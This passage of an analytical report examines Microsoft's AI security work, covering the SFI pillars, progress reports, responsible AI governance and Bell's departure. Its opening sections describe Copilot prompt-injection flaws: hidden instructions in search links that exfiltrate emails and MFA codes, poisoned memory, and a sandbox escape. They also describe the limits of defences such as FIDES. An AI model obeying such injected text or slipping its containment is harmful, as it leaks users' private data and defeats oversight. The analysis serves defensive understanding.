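The security company Varonis found two other flaws. One of them, SearchLeak, made public in June, let an attacker hide instructions in a link to Copilot's search page. One click could have exposed emails, passwords and documents, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*. Varonis called the flaw critical, but Microsoft scored its severity at only 6.5 because the victim had to click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). The attack combined prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws, just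 as the AI Red Team's attacks had combined old and new weaknesses.

CoSnitch, from August, also began with a link and scored 8.8, according to Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026). It could leave hostile material in Copilot's memory, the kind of failure the AI Red Team had described in its taxonomy 16 months earlier. Microsoft patched both flaws. In each case the attacker's text seems to have reached Copilot as if the user had typed it. If so, a system like FIDES, which treats the user's messages as trusted, would not have marked that text as untrusted.

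### Can a model learn to resist?

Bell's remark that every language model so far had proved breakable agrees with what Microsoft's testers had written a year earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues advised developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that a model given private information may reveal it. They cited theoretical and experimental work showing that a long enough prompt can draw out any text a model has some chance of producing. Training can make such a prompt harder to find. In the team's tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to manipulate.

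In one defence tested in the FIDES experiments, the model judges which tools it will need before starting a task and gives up the rest. This reduced successful injections from 152 to 20, which is still too many for an agent that can move money. Independent tests have generally found that defences do much worse once attackers know how the defences work and adapt to them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise argues that making a model more robust improves its safety in general but isn't a universal defence.

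Bell was therefore right that training alone was not enough for the models of his time. The Copilot flaws are weaker evidence about what training could eventually achieve, because they were failures of a whole product and don't show how much a better-trained model would have helped. They also complicate his case for containment, because one of the ReLeak attacks got out through a sandbox that Microsoft built to contain Copilot's code.

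Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to become much less dangerous, as the buffer overflow did. Attackers exploited that programming error heavily in the early 2000s, but layered defences have since reduced the danger, including protections in compilers and operating systems that work even when a programmer has made the mistake. FIDES is the closest equivalent among Microsoft's defences for AI agents, and the company still listed it as research in July 2025.

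## Did Microsoft's security programme and responsible AI commitments cover AI systems?

At first, Microsoft's company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), covered AI systems only as it covered any other software. Bell launched it with two colleagues in November 2023, and they wrote about AI mainly as something that would help defenders. Microsoft later added guidance on prompt injection and AI agents. Microsoft's responsible AI programme was separate, and Bell didn't run it.

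### From a memo to six pillars

In the summer of 2023, Microsoft discovered that Chinese state hackers, whom it calls Storm-0558, had got into the email accounts of senior US policymakers. That November, Microsoft announced the initiative by publishing a memo to staff from Bell, Rajesh Jha, who ran its office software, and Scott Guthrie, who ran its cloud and AI business.

The three executives promised to change how Microsoft develops software, strengthen its identity systems and respond faster to vulnerabilities. They planned to run automated code analysis on every commercial product, halve the time Microsoft took to deal with flaws in its cloud, and move signing keys, the secrets used to verify logins, into hardened hardware. The memo presents AI as a tool for building secure software and responding to flaws faster. Bell had warned three months earlier that attackers could manipulate language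 models, but the memo doesn't discuss that danger. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also emphasised AI as a security tool at the launch. He described using it to detect threats and stop attacks "at machine speed", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative puts AI at the heart of its security*.

The programme grew after two further setbacks. In January 2024, Microsoft reported a break-in by Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. In April, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks, published its findings on the Chinese break-in. Tom Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, quotes the board's verdict of a "cascade of security failures".

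Bell answered in May 2024 with Microsoft's *Security above all else*, which put security ahead of all other features and set three principles. Secure by design means considering security first when designing a product. Secure by default means switching protections on without asking the customer to do anything. Secure operations means continually improving controls and monitoring. Bell divided the work into six pillars:

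1. Protect identities and secrets.
2. Protect tenants (the separate environments in which organisations keep their accounts and data) and isolate production systems.
3. Protect networks.
4. Protect engineering systems.
5. Monitor and detect threats.
6. Accelerate response and remediation.

Bell matched the goals to the lessons of the Midnight Blizzard attack and to the board's recommendations, four for Microsoft and twelve for all cloud providers. Neither group of hackers broke in by manipulating an AI system, and none of the pillars is about AI.

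### How far the pillars reach

An AI assistant still runs on Microsoft's servers and uses its login systems, so the pillars protect it. The identity pillar requires every application to use system-managed credentials, so developers don't have to leave passwords in an assistant's code. The isolation pillar requires least privilege for all applications and users, a rule Bell later applied to agents in Agentic Zero Trust. Isolating customers' resources on the network also helps with the guarantee Bell wanted in 2023 that one customer's data could never reach another. The engineering pillar makes it harder for an intruder to alter the assistant.

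These measures offer much less protection against an email in which a stranger tells the assistant to forward a contract, because the stranger hasn't stolen a login or altered the code. Least privilege and monitoring can limit the damage, but none of the May 2024 goals requires developers to keep untrusted text from steering a model.

Bell told investors in December 2024 that Microsoft could add pillars if it found something it wasn't covering correctly, as it had after Midnight Blizzard. It still had six pillars in July 2026, and had put new AI guidance under those instead of creating a separate pillar for AI. On a page written when the November 2025 progress report was the latest, Microsoft lists seven new "patterns", or recommended practices, all about AI. Six are under the monitoring pillar, including those on prompt injection and agents' identities, and one is under the response pillar.

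Microsoft's pattern *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed. It recommends ten measures, including least privilege and the information-flow control that FIDES uses. Another measure, "tool chain analysis", assesses and blocks risky sequences of tool use, which addresses Bell's warning about dangerous combinations of abilities. Microsoft also lists drawbacks, including slower responses and false alarms that block legitimate work.

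The patterns are advice for any organisation. Microsoft measures its own progress against a separate list of objectives, none of which is specifically about securing AI systems. A product team could therefore help the company meet its targets for logins and logs while the team's AI assistant remained easy to manipulate.

Microsoft made a more direct change to its own engineering on 3 February 2026, the day before Nadella announced Bell's successor. It extended its Secure Development Lifecycle, the set of practices its developers follow, to cover the particular risks of AI. The 2023 memo had promised to modernise the same lifecycle by using AI. The new guidance is for developers who are building AI, and Microsoft (2026) lists six topics:

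- threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system
- monitoring
- protection of an AI system's memory
- agents' identities and access rights
- the release of models
- ways to shut an AI system down safely

Microsoft also wants developers to protect training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as carefully as source code. In its example, an attacker tampers with the training of a model that checks people's identities so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, and anyone with the picture could then get in. Least privilege for the model's tools wouldn't prevent this, because the model is used only to check who should be admitted.

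### What the progress reports measured

Microsoft announced its April 2025 progress report in *Securing our future* (2025) and reused the title for announcements in November 2025 and July 2026. The first two announcements appeared while Bell led security. The table separates using AI for defence from protecting AI systems.

| Report | AI as a defender's tool | AI as the thing defended |
| --- | --- | --- |
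| April 2025 | Behaviour-based detection models, with new policies and investigation methods, stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud | Security and safety reviews became part of AI development; researchers found 180 vulnerabilities in cloud and AI products |
| November 2025 | AI sorted vulnerability reports and fixed flaws in open-source components | Customers got an administrator role for Copilot, more control over agents and a tool for checking what data AI uses |
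| July 2026 | A system of several AI agents looked for weaknesses in cloud services, and engineers confirmed more than 90% of its findings | Customers could give agents managed identities; new hardware protected the keys used by cloud and AI workloads |

The reviews are the clearest sign in these announcements that Microsoft was securing its own AI. A specialist AI safety and security organisation led them, but Microsoft didn't say how many reviews took place, how many products they held back, or how many of the 180 vulnerabilities were in AI. Many of the other entries in the last column are features for customers. The administrator role, for example, lets someone manage Copilot without controlling the customer's whole system. This applies least privilege to the administrator, but it doesn't change what a hostile email can make the assistant do.

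Microsoft published much better data on ordinary security than on AI security. In April 2025, 92% of its employees' productivity accounts used phishing-resistant login. By July 2026, such logins protected 99.97% of user-device combinations. The announcements give no comparable figure for AI, such as the share of Microsoft's own agents with a named owner or the share of test prompt injections that succeed. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that 95% of employees had completed training on AI-powered attacks, but that training covered attackers who use AI rather than attacks on AI systems.

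Chambers, in *Microsoft makes ‘steady progress’ with Secure Future Initiative*, quotes Bell as seeing progress "in every area and engineering pillar" that November. Microsoft put the effort at the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers and called it the largest in the history of cybersecurity. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected an earlier version of this claim because Microsoft hadn't halted work on its main products, as it had for a security drive 22 years before, but judged the company sincere about doing better. The number of engineers shows how much effort Microsoft put in, but it is little evidence of how well the company's assistants resist attack.

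### Pay, deputies and performance reviews

Bell's organisation couldn't simply order product teams to change their work. Uren cites a 2022 profile in The Information reporting that long-serving managers had resisted Bell's proposals for responding to vulnerabilities because they thought his standards were too high. The May 2024 expansion gave those managers more reason to cooperate.

Bell announced that part of the pay of Microsoft's most senior leaders would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. He didn't specify how much of their pay or which milestones, so outsiders can't tell whether an insecure AI assistant would reduce an executive's pay.

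Microsoft also appointed deputy security chiefs within its product groups, including those that ship AI assistants. Bell told investors that each deputy attends the group's staff meetings, assesses its risks and answers to Igor Tsyganskiy, the chief information security officer, who worked for Bell. Deputies have to review their assessments with at least two others, which makes it harder for a product group to play down its own problems. Senior executives would review progress every week and the board every quarter. By April 2025, all 14 deputies had made an inventory of their risks.

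For everyone else, Microsoft made security a "core priority" that employees discuss in their performance reviews. Bell said the change began when Nadella told the company's vice-presidents to put security above all else. When one started to ask about an exception, Nadella repeated the instruction.

On the HatchWorks podcast, Bell offered the initiative as an example of how to build security awareness. He said Microsoft had wanted to reach people in sales and customer support as well as its engineers. He applied the same idea to AI, saying that several companies were letting models operate a person's screen and that users need to learn what they can safely trust a model to do. Awareness helps users decide what to trust a model with, but it can't prevent a zero-click attack.

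### The responsible AI commitments

Microsoft's rules for developing AI came from a different part of the company. In 2025, the people responsible were Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, and Teresa Hutson, who led the Trusted Technology Group, according to Hutson and Crampton (2025), *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Bell said little about these commitments and didn't mention them in the 2023 memo, the May 2024 announcement, his December 2024 talk to investors or the podcast.

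"Privacy and security" is one of the six principles behind Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. In July 2023, Microsoft and other AI companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models for security risks before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. When the British government asked Microsoft about its safety practices later that year, the company advised reading its answers together with OpenAI's because its products used OpenAI's most advanced models, so responsibility for securing those products was split between the two companies.

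Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025. The framework grew out of commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI developers made in May 2024, and it applies to the company's most capable models. Microsoft first tests a model's general skills, such as reasoning and software engineering. If the results are strong enough, it checks whether the model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out destructive cyberattacks, or could do expert work without supervision. It then rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical.

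The rating determines how well Microsoft must protect the weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without Microsoft's safeguards. For a high-risk model, the company encrypts the weights, restricts access mainly to core researchers and to safety and security staff, and has testers try to steal them. These measures should stop most criminal groups and insiders. For a critical-risk model, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. At one megabit per second, for example, a thief would need about three months to copy a terabyte of weights, which would give guards time to notice.

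Microsoft won't release a model until safeguards bring every rating down to low or medium. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it has promised to pause development and deployment. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision, subject to internal audit and board oversight.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added large-scale manipulation of people and loss of control to the list of dangers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Bell's account of double agents had left it out.

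The framework has little bearing on the email assistant. Microsoft uses it to rate what a model can do, but a model with no dangerous capabilities can still leak a contract if it has access to a mailbox. Protecting the model's weights doesn't prevent this either, because the attacker only has to send an email. Microsoft leaves such risks to its broader responsible AI programme. Its example is Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on websites. The team identified prompt injection as a risk, tested realistic attacks, added several layers of defence and first released the feature as a preview.

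Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in September 2026, is the latest account of the programme. It describes new ways of working out how attackers might target agents, and a central check before release that teams have dealt with the risks. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also reorganised the Responsible AI Standard around models, platform services and applications. That division makes sense for prompt injection, because the model, the service that supplies it with documents and the application that displays its answer may each need different protection. However, Copilot was still unsafe when the Transparency Report came out, because all three of the ReLeak routes for stealing data remained open.

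The responsible AI and security programmes overlapped. In September 2024, Microsoft presented SFI as the security part of its "Trustworthy AI" commitments, alongside safety and privacy. Its April 2025 progress report referred readers to the responsible AI report for how Microsoft operates AI systems securely. Yonatan Zunger also worked in both areas. Microsoft's *Yonatan Zunger posts* introduces him as a deputy security chief and the head of AI safety and security, and Technology Record's *Microsoft’s expanded SDL aims to advance ‘trustworthy AI’ as threats evolve* credits him with the February 2026 post about secure development. As a deputy, he was part of the structure that answered to Tsyganskiy, and through him to Bell. The security organisation therefore had a part in governing AI, although Bell didn't own the responsible AI commitments.

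### The change of February 2026

Nadella announced on 4 February 2026 that Hayete Gallot would replace Bell. Gallot had been president of customer experience at Google Cloud, and before that had spent more than 15 years in engineering and sales at Microsoft. Nadella said that he and Bell had planned the move for some time, because Bell wanted to work as an engineer again instead of running an organisation. In his most recent announced role, Bell left the security organisation to improve engineering quality across Microsoft, reporting directly to Nadella.

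Uren read the change as a sign that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its own products secure. He argued that the company had taken security seriously only under government pressure, and that this pressure was gone because the Trump administration had disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board. He also cited the announcement, in which Nadella praised Gallot's work on building and selling products and mentioned strong adoption and customer growth.

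Uren's history is persuasive, since Microsoft greatly expanded the programme only a month after the board's report. His reading of the announcement is less persuasive, because Nadella called security a core priority and appointed Ales Holecek, who had led engineering on several of Microsoft's main platforms, as chief architect for security. Selling security wasn't new either, as Bell had run a large security business and promoted it to investors. Nadella's account is also limited evidence, because a chief executive has good reason to describe any departure as planned. Uren and Nadella could both be right, since Bell may have wanted to return to engineering and Nadella may have wanted a successor who was better at sales.

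Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that the company had kept the deputy security chiefs and added more than 100 ways of detecting attacks that year, bringing the total to over 350. Microsoft had rated 16 of its 28 objectives as nearly complete or significantly advanced in April 2025, and 17 in its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). By the July 2026 report, 18 had reached at least that stage, including three that had met their targets.

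This suggests that Microsoft hasn't abandoned its security programme. But Microsoft chose the measures and graded itself, much of the work began under Bell, and five months is a short time to see a new leader's effect. When Microsoft announced the July report, it didn't mention whether executives' pay still depended on security, which would test Uren's claim more directly.
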